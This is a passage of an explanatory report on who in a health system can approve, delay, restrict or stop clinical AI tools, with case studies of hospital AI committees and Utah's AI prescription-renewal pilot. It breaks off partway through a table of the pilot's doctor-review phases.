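# Who can approve, delay or stop clinical AI in a health system, and when review should happen

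## Clinical AI and the decisions a health system must make about it

Clinical AI is software that uses a statistical or machine-learning model to inform, document or carry out patient care. The term covers a score that warns of sepsis, a program that writes up a consultation, and an automated caller that checks on people after an eye operation. Government regulators examine some of these products before they go on sale, but for most of them, a hospital or a health system (a group of hospitals and clinics under one management) decides whether to use them with patients, on what terms, and when to switch them off. Health systems differ a good deal in who holds that power, and a committee that can stop a tool in some systems can only give written advice in others.

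### Five kinds of tool

A risk score is a number calculated from the data in a patient's electronic health record. Epic Systems, the leading US seller of health record software, offers one for sepsis, a dangerous response to infection and a major cause of death in hospitals. Every 15 minutes the model gives each emergency or admitted patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. By August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the model's second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that version at four health systems. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With thresholds set this way, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients went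 on to meet the criteria for sepsis, so most alerts were false alarms.

Image readers search scans, photographs or video for signs of disease. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Other specialties use image readers too. During a colonoscopy, detection software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor steers the camera. Doctors who use it find more adenomas, the growths that can turn into cancer, but it is less clear whether patients end up better off. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that a 2025 guideline panel of the American Gastroenterological Association could not recommend for or against routine use.

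An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. Cleveland Clinic first deployed a vendor's scribe in its outpatient clinics, then began working with the vendor on emergency and inpatient care, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*. In *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, Wright, Nall and colleagues (2026) studied a launch across a whole academic health system at once.

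A record summariser answers questions about one patient's chart. At Duke University Health System, a clinician can type "summarize this admission" into Scout, which runs on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and get a written answer in which each claim links to the note or test result behind it. Yeh, Gao and colleagues, who work at the institute that built Scout, report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) that it cut the time such tasks took by 37.6% in a randomised trial, and that a manual check of 187 of its claims found no fabrications. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, which limits but doesn't eliminate the harm it can do. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked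 plausible, and only someone who knew the conventions of clinical notes would have spotted the error. The clinicians caught it before any such summary reached a chart.

Some tools talk to patients with no clinician on the line. Dora, from the British company Ufonia, telephones people after cataract surgery and asks a fixed set of questions about redness, pain, poorer vision, flashing lights and floaters. A classifier sorts each answer into a preset category and gives it a confidence score. If the score is too low, Dora asks again, up to twice, and refers the patient to a clinician if it still has no usable answer. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, tested a Dutch version on 105 patients in Maastricht, alongside their normal care. A week after surgery, Dora flagged 51 of 87 patients, including the only one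 a clinician had flagged in a separate call, so the reported sensitivity of 100% is based on one patient. At four weeks, it cleared four patients who turned out, at the clinic, to need a change in their care. Three of them had inflammation without symptoms, which questions about symptoms would not have detected. Newer telephone agents, such as the one in *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, use a language model to hold an open-ended conversation.

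These tools fail in different ways. A score for one disease can lose accuracy when it moves to a new hospital. A language model can write a fluent sentence that has no factual basis, or change its answer when the user rewords the question. Software that takes several steps on its own needs firm limits on what it may do and a way to hand over to a human when it gets stuck. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe roughly the same types and point out that newer products mix them, so a reviewer has to judge the models, data, outside software and staff together.

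### Bought, built or switched on

Clinical AI leaves the clearest record when a health system buys it, because someone requests a budget, signs a contract and schedules an installation. A hospital can require a review at any of those steps. Dora and Cleveland Clinic's scribe both come from outside companies.

Health systems with their own engineers can build instead, as Duke did with Scout. Stanford researchers found no comparable tool on the market for drafting discharge summaries, so they wrote MedAgentBrief, which Stanford deployed on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital (Stanford, 2026). Building also takes less skill than it used to. In March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, a platform that lets any health system employee set up an AI agent without writing code, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*. Staff could start using such an agent on a ward without a purchase order or a project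 team.

AI can also enter a health system through an update to software it already uses. Epic released its own scribe, AI Charting, on February 4, 2026, according to Awesome Capital's *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026), and a hospital that already runs Epic's record has no new supplier to vet. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* found that such hospitals were far more likely than others to adopt generative AI early. Leaders still choose among the new features, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems navigate Epic’s growing AI portfolio* describes them doing after Epic's annual user meeting. But they can only choose among features they know about, and the people who request a technology often "aren't aware that AI is embedded in the product", one health-system leader says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling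 the rise of ‘shadow AI’*.

### From idea to retirement

However a health system acquires a tool, it needs a deployment team, the staff who propose, install and run it. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, say the team should include someone who knows the clinical work the tool will affect (here, the clinical owner) and someone who understands the software (the technical owner), even when a vendor supplies the tool. The team records what the tool is for, what could go wrong, how serious the harm could be, and which measurements would reveal a problem. It also plans a fallback workflow, which is how staff will deliver care when the tool is off. If the hospital is buying the tool, it should get commitments from the vendor at this stage, while it can still walk away. Joyce and colleagues say it should require notice of any version change that may affect patient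 safety.

Regulatory clearance does not establish that a tool suits a particular hospital. Most AI devices reach the US market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, and Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 3 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial that measured patient outcomes. Clearance also does not account for local conditions, namely who the hospital's patients are, how its laboratory and scanners work, and whether its staff have time to act on the tool's output.

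Local validation addresses those questions by measuring the tool's performance on the health system's own patients. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. A perfect model gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies and found 0.65. Wong and colleagues found that the second version did better at every site they studied, but its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, after each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. One cause of trouble was that the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count comes back. At Michigan 30% of sepsis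 cases fell into that gap, against 10% at Emory, a difference that a hospital would be unlikely to learn about from a brochure.

Tests on past records tend to overstate a model's performance, though, so some hospitals add silent testing, in which they run the tool on live patient data and hide its output from the people giving care. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The investigators found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. Some decline at this step seems to be common. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, cite a review of 75 silent evaluations in which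 performance often fell. Silent testing isn't always possible. The four health systems with the sepsis model, for example, already relied on the old version for alerts and could not go without them, so they switched to the new version and ran the old one silently behind it.

Go-live is when a tool's output first reaches clinicians or patients in routine care. Duke officially launched Scout on July 9, 2026, opening it to 8,306 accounts, after a security approval on April 3 and confirmation from the compliance office and the algorithm oversight committee on April 27. But 867 people had already used Scout under a research protocol that required consent and training, the first of them in September 2025. Access continued to expand during the security and governance reviews. Anyone who wants a review "before go-live" therefore has to specify which date they mean.

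Updates, including small fixes, change the tool that reviewers approved. Epic's second sepsis model has the same name and purpose as the first, but it uses a different statistical method and needs its own threshold. In May 2026 Scout's developers found that the tool could in principle answer without evidence if one of its components failed partway through a search. They moved the evidence check to the last step before the answer and added two tests that now run before every release. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends renewed validation after any material update. A tool can also perform worse without being updated, because patients, practice and data change, which is known as drift.

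Retirement, the planned and permanent removal of a tool, gets the least attention and does not happen automatically. More than 100 organisations still used Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, three years after its successor came out. Removing a tool also carries risks. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* warns that ties to the record system can make it hard to go back to an earlier version, and that an abrupt change can endanger patients if clinicians have adapted their work to the tool.

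### The decisions available

At each of these points, whoever decides can do more than say yes or no. Approval lets the tool move to its next stage. Conditional approval does the same within limits of scope or time, or subject to required results, and it lapses if the conditions are not met. Delay keeps the tool at its current stage until a question is answered, and a delay with no end date amounts to a refusal. Restriction limits who may use the tool, on which patients, or for what purpose. Duke did this when it opened Scout to physicians and advanced practice providers but left registered nurses out of the July expansion. A pause switches the tool off temporarily pending review, and retirement switches it off permanently.

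| Point in the tool's life | Decisions open | What one might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and purchase | Approve, approve with conditions, delay, refuse | Buy the scribe only if the vendor promises notice of version changes |
| Local validation and silent testing | Approve, approve with conditions, delay, restrict | Hold back the kidney model until its accuracy recovers |
| Go-live | Approve, approve with conditions, delay, restrict | Start on one 24-bed unit, with results due in three months |
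| Update | Approve, delay, restrict, pause | Keep the old sepsis score until the new one has a local threshold |
| Routine use | Restrict, pause, retire | Switch off the telephone agent and have nurses make the calls |

A decision to delay or pause a clinical AI tool is more disruptive the later it comes. Before go-live, a delay mostly inconveniences the people who wanted the tool. After go-live, staff have built their work around it, and the safety of a pause depends on the workflow they fall back on.

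### Deciding and advising

This leaves open who makes the decision. Suppose a hospital's AI committee reviews a program that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The program does well in the emergency department, but it misses one in three collapsed lungs on portable X-rays from intensive care. The committee votes unanimously to keep it off until the vendor has fixed the problem. The head of radiology wants it on because the department is short of staff and winter is coming.

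A hospital committee might review an AI tool that misses a third of collapsed lungs on intensive care patients' scans, and vote against using it. If the hospital's rules forbid the IT department to switch on a clinical AI tool without the committee's recorded approval, the tool stays off. But if the same vote is only a recommendation to the head of radiology, the head of radiology can lawfully turn the tool on anyway, and it will be used on those patients.

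Under the first set of rules the committee is a deciding body, meaning a person or committee whose refusal prevents a tool from going live or staying live. Under the second it is an advisory body, which reviews and recommends while someone else may lawfully go ahead against its advice. Health systems use similar names for both. At UC Davis Health, an Analytics Oversight Committee assesses each AI tool and determines whether it should move forward, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Bryan Health's Data and AI Governance Workgroup is advisory. Joyce and colleagues describe how it gathers assessments from five specialist groups and gives the implementation team a consolidated risk profile, so that the team can deal with problems early. They would let the deployment team, a separate governance team or senior members of the governance body have the final say on safety, but they want each health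 system to write down which of these has it.

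## Giving a review body the power to say no

Joyce and colleagues want each health system to write down who has the final say on safety, but a policy such as "no clinical AI goes live without committee approval" works only if the people who control money, staff and software act on it. Parker, Economou and Silcox (2024), in *AI Governance in Health Systems*, found three arrangements among the US health systems they spoke to. At some, the person whose budget pays for the tool decides, using the review as guidance. At others, the review team or a larger governance group decides. Elsewhere, executives keep some or all of the decision and rely on the reviewers' recommendations. Some review groups could veto a tool, while others could only raise concerns and suggest fixes.

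### Where blocking power comes from

In an American hospital, authority starts with the governing board. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* for governing bodies makes the board legally responsible for the conduct of any hospital that takes part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Few boards could review hundreds of AI projects themselves, so they delegate. A board can resolve that no clinical AI tool goes live without the AI committee's approval, and that resolution binds the chief executive as much as the head of radiology. The board remains legally responsible and can take the power back, but it learns of a breach only if somebody reports one.

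A committee's charter sets out its purpose, membership and voting rules. NRC Health's *Sample Charter* (2024), a template for an AI task force, gives the group's principal purpose as developing recommendations. A hospital that adopts that wording creates an advisory body, however senior its members are.

Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* has much stronger terms. Endorsing an AI tool requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of nine departments represented, so one member can hold up an endorsement. The committee can also have a new model run in the background for six months before deciding whether the model belongs in clinical work. But the tool's sponsors only "should seek" endorsement before they ask for IT staff or put the tool into use, and after getting it they still apply to other bodies for money and people. The vote matters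 mostly because the IT department looks to the committee for guidance before committing its own resources.

Medical-staff rules govern people rather than software. A second *Condition of participation* (2015) in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a hospital to have an organised medical staff that is responsible for the quality of medical care and works under board-approved bylaws. The doctors could therefore write a bylaw forbidding members to use any clinical AI tool that the committee has not cleared. It would take effect only after the board approved it, according to federal guidance reproduced in NAMSS's *Medicare COP Summary* (2020). Such a rule would cover a doctor using an unapproved app on a private phone, which no purchasing rule can do. It would do little about an automated caller run by the scheduling office, and it would mostly work after the fact, through discipline.

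Control over purchasing is a more direct way to say no. Whoever has to sign a contract can stop the purchase by not signing, and a committee shares that power if the purchasing office won't process an AI contract without its approval. *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization's needs* (Henry, 2025) describes a governance toolkit from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation. The toolkit lists "contracting and signatory authority" among the older policies to recheck once a hospital has an AI policy. If a department head can sign for a subscription alone, the purchase can bypass the committee.

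A contract can also create a power to stop the tool later. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, want health systems to secure notice of material changes, access to audit logs, and the right to pause, restrict or disable a tool, return to an earlier version where feasible, and end the contract. A hospital has to bargain for these terms because the law doesn't guarantee them to every buyer, but it can try again at renewal. Contract terms don't help with a tool that needs no purchase, such as one the hospital's own engineers wrote or a feature that arrives in an update.

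A hospital can also require a recorded committee vote before anyone in the IT department turns on a feature in the live record system or connects outside software to it. Because IT staff hold the permissions for both, the committee can then block a tool no matter who paid for it, including home-built tools and vendor updates. IT staff can use the same permissions to turn a tool off in an emergency. But this control covers only tools that run through the hospital's own systems, and it works only if the hospital knows what is running. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee and 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in clinical settings.

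### How a committee gets bypassed

The program discussed earlier, which misses collapsed lungs on intensive care X-rays, could come into use even at a hospital whose AI committee has a charter as demanding as Michigan's, with unanimous votes and a long silent test. Suppose the board has delegated no authority to the committee, the purchasing office has never heard of it, and the IT department takes no instructions from it. The head of radiology pays for the program from the department's budget and signs a one-year contract. The vendor runs the software on its own servers and sends results to the image viewer the radiologists already use. No one has to ask the committee, which finds out four months later when a member hears a radiologist complain about the alerts. Even a unanimous vote against the program would not stop it from running.

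Nobody in that story broke a rule or hid anything. In practice, a bypass can be even less visible when the AI arrives in an update to approved software. Health systems told Parker and colleagues that they find AI added this way hard to spot. IT and procurement staff catch some tools as they come in but miss others.

A hospital can also write the bypass into its own procedures. Under the AMA toolkit described in Henry (2025), *Implementing health AI?*, a hospital's AI working group considers whether some tools may skip the standard review and where to set the threshold. The question is sensible, since a spelling checker shouldn't need a full committee review. But whoever sets the threshold also limits the committee's power, and if the deployment team classifies its own tool, it can usually find a reason to call it low risk.

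Decision-makers can also override the reviewers. According to Parker and colleagues, when reviewers recommend against a tool because of specific risks and decision-makers want it anyway, the reviewers may be asked to work out how to reduce those risks with the developer or the tool's internal owner. This may well make patients safer, but it means the reviewers help launch a tool they recommended against.

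### A test for any committee

Five questions separate a committee that can stop a tool from one that can't.

1. Can a tool go live without the committee's vote? Look for a step that somebody has to complete, such as a signature or a change to the record system, and that they may not complete without the vote. A duty to submit a tool for review is weaker than a duty to pass. Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, puts every AI use through a structured review, which still leaves open what happens after a bad one.
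2. Can it stop a tool that is already in use? Michigan Medicine's charter sets out how a tool gains an endorsement, but no procedure for taking one away.
3. Who may overrule it, and must they give reasons? Somebody always can, if only the board. It matters whether the rules name that person and whether the decision leaves a written trace.
4. Does it hold a contractual or technical lever, directly or through an office that follows its decisions?
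5. Does it get information from outside the deployment team? A committee that sees only the sponsor's slides will rarely find a reason to use the power it has.

A committee's authority can differ before and after a tool goes live. It may control every go-live but have no say afterwards, so it decides whether new tools are introduced but can only advise on those already in use.

### CommonSpirit and Intermountain

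The best public evidence of a committee refusing AI proposals comes from CommonSpirit Health, a Catholic system of about 150 hospitals. Its data and AI governance committee includes clinicians, ethicists, lawyers, finance staff and security specialists, and Wicklund's *What's Holding AI Back?* (2025) reports that it meets every two weeks. The American Hospital Association's article *Avoiding Missteps* reports that the committee has 25 members and has rejected 17 proposed uses. Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, gave Wicklund three kinds of reason for refusals: doubts that a tool worked clinically, worries about what an outside company might do with data, and algorithmic bias. Some refusals come as early as development or vendor talks. Anita Ho, an ethics vice president at CommonSpirit, described "a complete stop" to such work over privacy and human dignity (Catholic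 Health World, *CommonSpirit reviews clinical, ethical aspects in data and AI decision-making*, 2025).

The most telling case involves an ambient scribe that CommonSpirit already had under contract. When the contract was being renegotiated, the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data, and the committee dropped the vendor. The committee can therefore use contract terms to remove an existing product. But this dispute was about data and came up at renewal. Neither AHA nor Wicklund reports whether the committee could switch off a scribe in the middle of a contract because its notes were wrong.

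They also don't establish whether a higher body can override a refusal. Proposals at CommonSpirit go first to data management and patient advisory councils, then to the governance committee, and finally to an IT executive steering committee. Barchi told Wicklund that most if not all refusals come from the governance committee. The steering committee may always accept those refusals, or it may have the power to reverse them and not yet have done so.

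In October 2025, Barchi counted 15 refusals and about 200 tools in use. By the time he spoke at an AHA summit in Denver, the figures were 17 and 260, so the system had added about 60 tools and two refusals. These counts don't give a refusal rate, because sponsors may withdraw or rework weak proposals before a vote, and this should happen often if people take the committee seriously. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI at CommonSpirit*, Barchi says the refusals prove "it's a viable and good safety system", but they prove only that the committee can refuse. To know whether it refused the right 17, someone would have to follow up on what happened with the tools it approved.

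At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, chief executive Rob Allen wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee instead of setting up a separate AI committee. Below the board, cross-functional groups called PULSE teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own domains, with a target of 30 days from idea to decision. Riskier uses go to higher levels of the organization, some as far as the board. Intermountain has about 300 AI projects under way, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Intermountain turns AI into a tailwind*.

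Intermountain's design has about as strong a source of authority as possible, because nobody there outranks the board and a refusal doesn't depend on another office's authority. It is much weaker on independence, because the team that approves a project also carries it out. The 30-day target is also hard to reconcile with serious testing. Michigan's committee can ask for six months of background running, which wouldn't fit within Intermountain's 30 days unless a "go" decision only approves testing.

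Allen gave AHA an example of an error that can get through. A nurse had noted that housekeeping was getting a room ready for its next occupant, and a summarising tool wrote that staff had "cleaned the patient". No one has reported any harm from the mistake. AHA does not report who at Intermountain could have turned off the tool if the error had been more serious.

### Yale New Haven, Mayo Clinic and the AMA's model

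Yale New Haven Health added an AI implementation advisory committee to its existing digital governance instead of creating a separate structure, because it expects AI to spread quickly through its software. About 15% of its digital health applications were openly using AI in late 2025, and Lee Schwamm, its chief digital health officer and the committee's chair, thought the share could reach 60% within a year. Schwamm said in *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance* (Cheney, 2025) that the committee's recommendations go forward into deployment, go back for refinement, or get declined.

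Going by its name and that description, the committee advises and someone later in the process decides. Cheney does not report who. This matters less than it would elsewhere because the committee includes the chief information officer, the chief quality officer and the vice president of clinical applications, who are unlikely to install a tool they have voted against. But their power comes from the jobs they hold, so if they left the committee, it would lose that power.

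*Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues, 2024) describes several advisory bodies at Mayo Clinic. Patients and community members sit on the Health Data and Technology Advisory Board, where researchers, clinicians and administrators can present a project and hear the members' concerns. Specialists on an AI translation advisory board judge whether a tool suits clinical use. They study the setting themselves, and can find that the intended users don't want the tool or that it targets the wrong step in the work. A third body, the Biomedical Ethics and AI Advisory Council, advises the leadership and writes institutional policies.

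These boards do better than any of the others on outside information, because they hear from patients and do their own research on the ward. Stroud and colleagues don't say that the boards can stop a tool, and a project team "can" go to the patient board but apparently doesn't have to. Stroud and colleagues distinguish these approaches from traditional governance structures, so another body at Mayo may well have the power to stop a tool.

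The AMA offers a template, whereas the other examples are working arrangements. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes three tiers: executives give top-level support and delegate the work, advisory councils review technologies and deal with clinical concerns, and front-line staff in each specialty help to develop and deploy the tools. The word "advisory" suggests that the councils have no veto. However, under the toolkit described in *Adopting health AI in your organization?* (Henry, 2025), a tool's sponsor brings pilot results to the governance committee, which decides whether the tool is ready for wider use. The committee can therefore block wider use, but this review comes after the pilot, when the tool may already have reached one department's patients. Neither article identifies who can overrule the committee, or who can end a tool's use once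 it has spread.

| Design | Can a tool go live without its vote? | Can it stop a live tool? | Who may overrule it? | Lever | Information from outside the deployment team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSpirit's committee | Apparently not | It ended a scribe contract at renewal; otherwise unknown | An executive committee sits above it; its power to reverse a refusal is unknown | Contract | Patient advisory councils |
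| Intermountain's PULSE teams | Apparently not | Unknown | The board decides some risky uses | The teams carry out the projects themselves | Unknown |
| Yale New Haven's committee | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Members' own executive posts | Unknown; people who build tools are members |
| Mayo's advisory boards | Apparently yes | No such power reported | Leadership takes or leaves the advice | None reported | Patients, and the boards' own research |
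| AMA's model | A pilot perhaps, wide use no | Not specified | Not specified | Each hospital sets its own | Front-line specialists |

The column on live tools is nearly empty. Health systems readily report what they turned down and how fast they decide, but say much less about who may withdraw a tool from use.

### Advice or a veto

There is a respectable case for leaving reviewers without a veto, and the best argument for it is accountability. The board is legally responsible for the hospital's conduct, and the executives answer to the board. If a committee of 25 blocks a tool that would have caught cancers, no single member has to explain why, whereas an executive who takes advice and then decides is accountable for the result either way. Parker and colleagues add that executives can keep the choice of tools in line with the organisation's overall strategy, which, in their view, reviewers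 shouldn't set.

Advisers can also include people, such as patients, whom a hospital would hesitate to give a vote. Sponsors may be more candid with someone who can help them than with someone who can stop the project, and reviewers may record a tentative worry more freely when it won't stop the project by itself. This argument is based on how people behave in meetings. It could be right, but an advisory role could also make reviewers less candid, since those whose objections never change anything tend to stop raising them.

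Delay can also do real harm. CommonSpirit built a tool that helps its emergency departments in Arizona recognise possible victims of human trafficking, and Barchi told AHA that he wished it could spread faster. But it isn't clear that the power to refuse makes a committee slow. CommonSpirit's committee refuses proposals and meets every two weeks. The AI committee at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, which one of its leaders calls a think tank, meets quarterly with extra sessions as needed, according to TechTarget's *How health systems are facilitating AI governance*. Michigan's unanimity rule and monthly meetings probably delay decisions more than the veto does.

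A veto matters when an executive wants to go ahead against the reviewers' advice. For example, the department may be short of staff and the vendor's discount about to expire, while the reviewers still want three more months of data. AHA concluded from its summit that "Governance that can't say no isn't governance." A veto also helps in negotiation, because a vendor has more reason to make concessions when the hospital's negotiator can't waive a requirement set by the reviewers.

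Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, favour giving a review body the power to say no. They reviewed published frameworks for AI in healthcare and built a five-level scale from them. A site reaches the level for putting tools into production only if it has a named governance body with decision rights, documented internal validation that includes checks across patient groups, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. A site's weakest area determines its level, so excellent monitoring can't make up for a committee that only advises. The scale summarises what experts recommend, though, and organisational structure was one of the less discussed subjects in those frameworks. Parker and colleagues concluded from interviews that quite different structures can be effective. Neither group measured whether patients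 did better when a review body had a veto.

A hospital can let the committee's refusal stand unless one named executive overrules it in writing, with reasons, and sends a copy to the board. This keeps someone accountable, which is the strongest argument for making the committee only advisory, without letting an executive go ahead quietly. An executive with a good reason needs about an hour to write it down, while one without a good reason has to put that on record. That seems a small burden for tools that could seriously hurt patients. The rule works only if nobody can sign the contract or switch the tool on until the document exists.

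### Keeping reviewers apart from the deployment team

People who want a tool are unlikely to veto it. Joyce and colleagues want a separate governance team to oversee each deployment and, "if possible", to share no members with the deployment team.

Some health systems deliberately do close to the opposite. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?*, the leader of the California health system's governance committee says that those who will use, implement, maintain or govern a tool all have "a seat at the table". Yale New Haven's committee also includes people who develop and implement AI tools. This is probably because a nurse who will get the alerts knows things about a sepsis score that an ethicist doesn't, and the engineer who wrote the software knows where it fails.

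A committee can meet both needs by giving some participants a seat but no vote. At Michigan Medicine, the core departments vote, while several IT teams and researchers attend and contribute without voting. A hospital could also have voting members step out when the committee decides on their own projects, as members of research ethics boards do.

Separating reviewers from the deployment team does not give them independent information, however. In the process Joyce and colleagues describe, the governance team mostly reviews what the deployment team has prepared, including the local validation. Parker and colleagues found that reviewers get their facts from the developer or the tool's internal champion, both of whom want the tool to go ahead. Even when they are honest, their evidence can look too favourable because they test only the cases they thought of. A committee with its own analyst can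 ask for other cases. Michigan's committee has a data science lead, and its charter provides for extracting data from the clinical systems and analysing it.

Small hospitals can't do much of this. Parker and colleagues found governance teams of one to three people, who sometimes relied on the developer's own performance figures and checked local performance through informal pilots or after launch. Batchelder and Dale, in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, present the AI committee at North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Newport, Vermont, as a practical model for others. In a hospital that size, though, the doctor who wants the scribe may share an office with the doctor who reviews it, or be the same person. Liu and Liu suggest that such organisations have an existing safety lead receive concerns, and that regional networks provide shared assessment expertise and an independent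 place to escalate disputes. The hospital would still make the decision and be accountable for it.

### Letting patients pause a tool

The voting reviewers described so far all work for the health system. Jialin Liu, of West China Hospital, and Siru Liu, of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, argue that such review is incomplete even when every reviewer does the job well. They distinguish institutional approval, the regulatory, professional and organisational permissions that let a hospital use a tool, from public authorization. Public authorization requires that the hospital be able to justify its use of the tool to the people subject to it, and that those people have a real chance to influence the terms and challenge them later.

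Liu and Liu give the example of software that sorts referrals by urgency but doesn't diagnose patients. It may sort accurately by its makers' definition of "urgent". But that definition moves some patients up the queue and others down, and evidence of accuracy can't show that it was the right one. A regulator may have reviewed the device, and the hospital's committee may have reviewed safety and privacy, but possibly no one took responsibility for defending the definition. Liu and Liu call this an "unclaimed decision".

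Their remedy would give affected people more power as the stakes rise. For a low-impact tool that patients can easily avoid, patients would advise and the hospital would owe them a reasoned reply. For a consequential tool, their representatives would help set the conditions of use, the monitoring priorities and the triggers for review. For a tool that has high impact, affects rights or can't in practice be avoided, the hospital would formally delegate to those representatives the power to demand reconsideration or pause deployment, within the law and the hospital's own authority. The power would be collective, so a single patient could not shut down a service that others share. A named body would settle disagreements and publish its reasons along with any dissent, and disputes could go to a body outside the deploying team. A majority of patients could not remove a safety duty or a protection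 against discrimination.

This goes well beyond anything at Mayo, whose patient board gives advice, and beyond what CommonSpirit has described for its patient councils. It is also hard to put into practice. Many health systems told Parker and colleagues that they wanted to involve patients but met legal and logistical obstacles to letting non-employees see the full review. A group that can't see the validation results is poorly placed to decide on a pause. Health systems also had trouble finding patients with relevant expertise or training them. Some brought in ethicists who know the research on patients' opinions, or consulted their existing patient committees.

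Liu and Liu's argument is about what hospitals owe people, and nobody has tested their scheme. They accept that it could delay useful tools, wear out the volunteers and favor big organisations, and that no procedure can guarantee that the people taking part speak for everyone affected. A patient group's power to pause a tool also needs the same support as any committee's. The board has to delegate it, the contract has to allow it, and somebody in IT has to act when the group calls for a pause.

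Liu and Liu want every consequential tool to have at least one trigger, fixed in advance, that a named person or body outside the deploying team can use to force a formal review. That body could be a patient body, the clinical safety office or an ethics committee. This would take much less work than the rest of the proposal. They suggest that hospitals track the share of their consequential tools that have such a trigger. Most of the work in calculating that share would be finding out which tools the hospital has.

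## When reviewers can only recommend: Utah's AI prescription renewals

In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. The state refused the next day, and the pilot continued. It was a state programme rather than a hospital's, and patients used the service directly through a company's website. It is still an unusually well-documented case of an advisory body objecting to clinical AI and failing to stop it, because the state has published the agreement, the board's letter and its own reply.

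### What Utah agreed to

The company, Doctronic, runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. To renew a prescription in Utah, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, from vitamin D to blood thinners.

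The law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, so Doctronic needed the state to waive some rules. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can do this for a limited time, but only if the agency that regulates the field, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, also signs. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, it was signed on October 23 and 24, 2025. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026.

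Under the agreement, the AI may authorise renewals, and the division promises not to enforce the rule against unlicensed practice for that one activity. The division also relaxes parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep a medical record that the patient can see. It won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the doctor has no direct contact with patients. Patients can still sue, and privacy law and federal law still apply, although the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

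The office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The office's director can also change the safety plan in writing after consulting the division. The division could have blocked the pilot by refusing to sign, but the termination clause does not let it end the pilot afterwards. The medical board did not sign, and its only role in the safety plan is to receive performance results.

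The board's request was not binding, because the board only advises the division and the Department of Commerce, which contains both the division and the AI office. In the terms used for hospital committees, the board is an advisory body, while the office and the division are the deciding bodies.

### When the doctor's check moves

Doctronic's safety plan has three phases. In each phase, the AI must hand complicated cases to a doctor, and a patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

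| Phase | Renewals covered | When a doctor reviews them | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients (now 250 renewals in each medication group) | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | All |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | All |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Afterwards, monthly | 5% to 10% |

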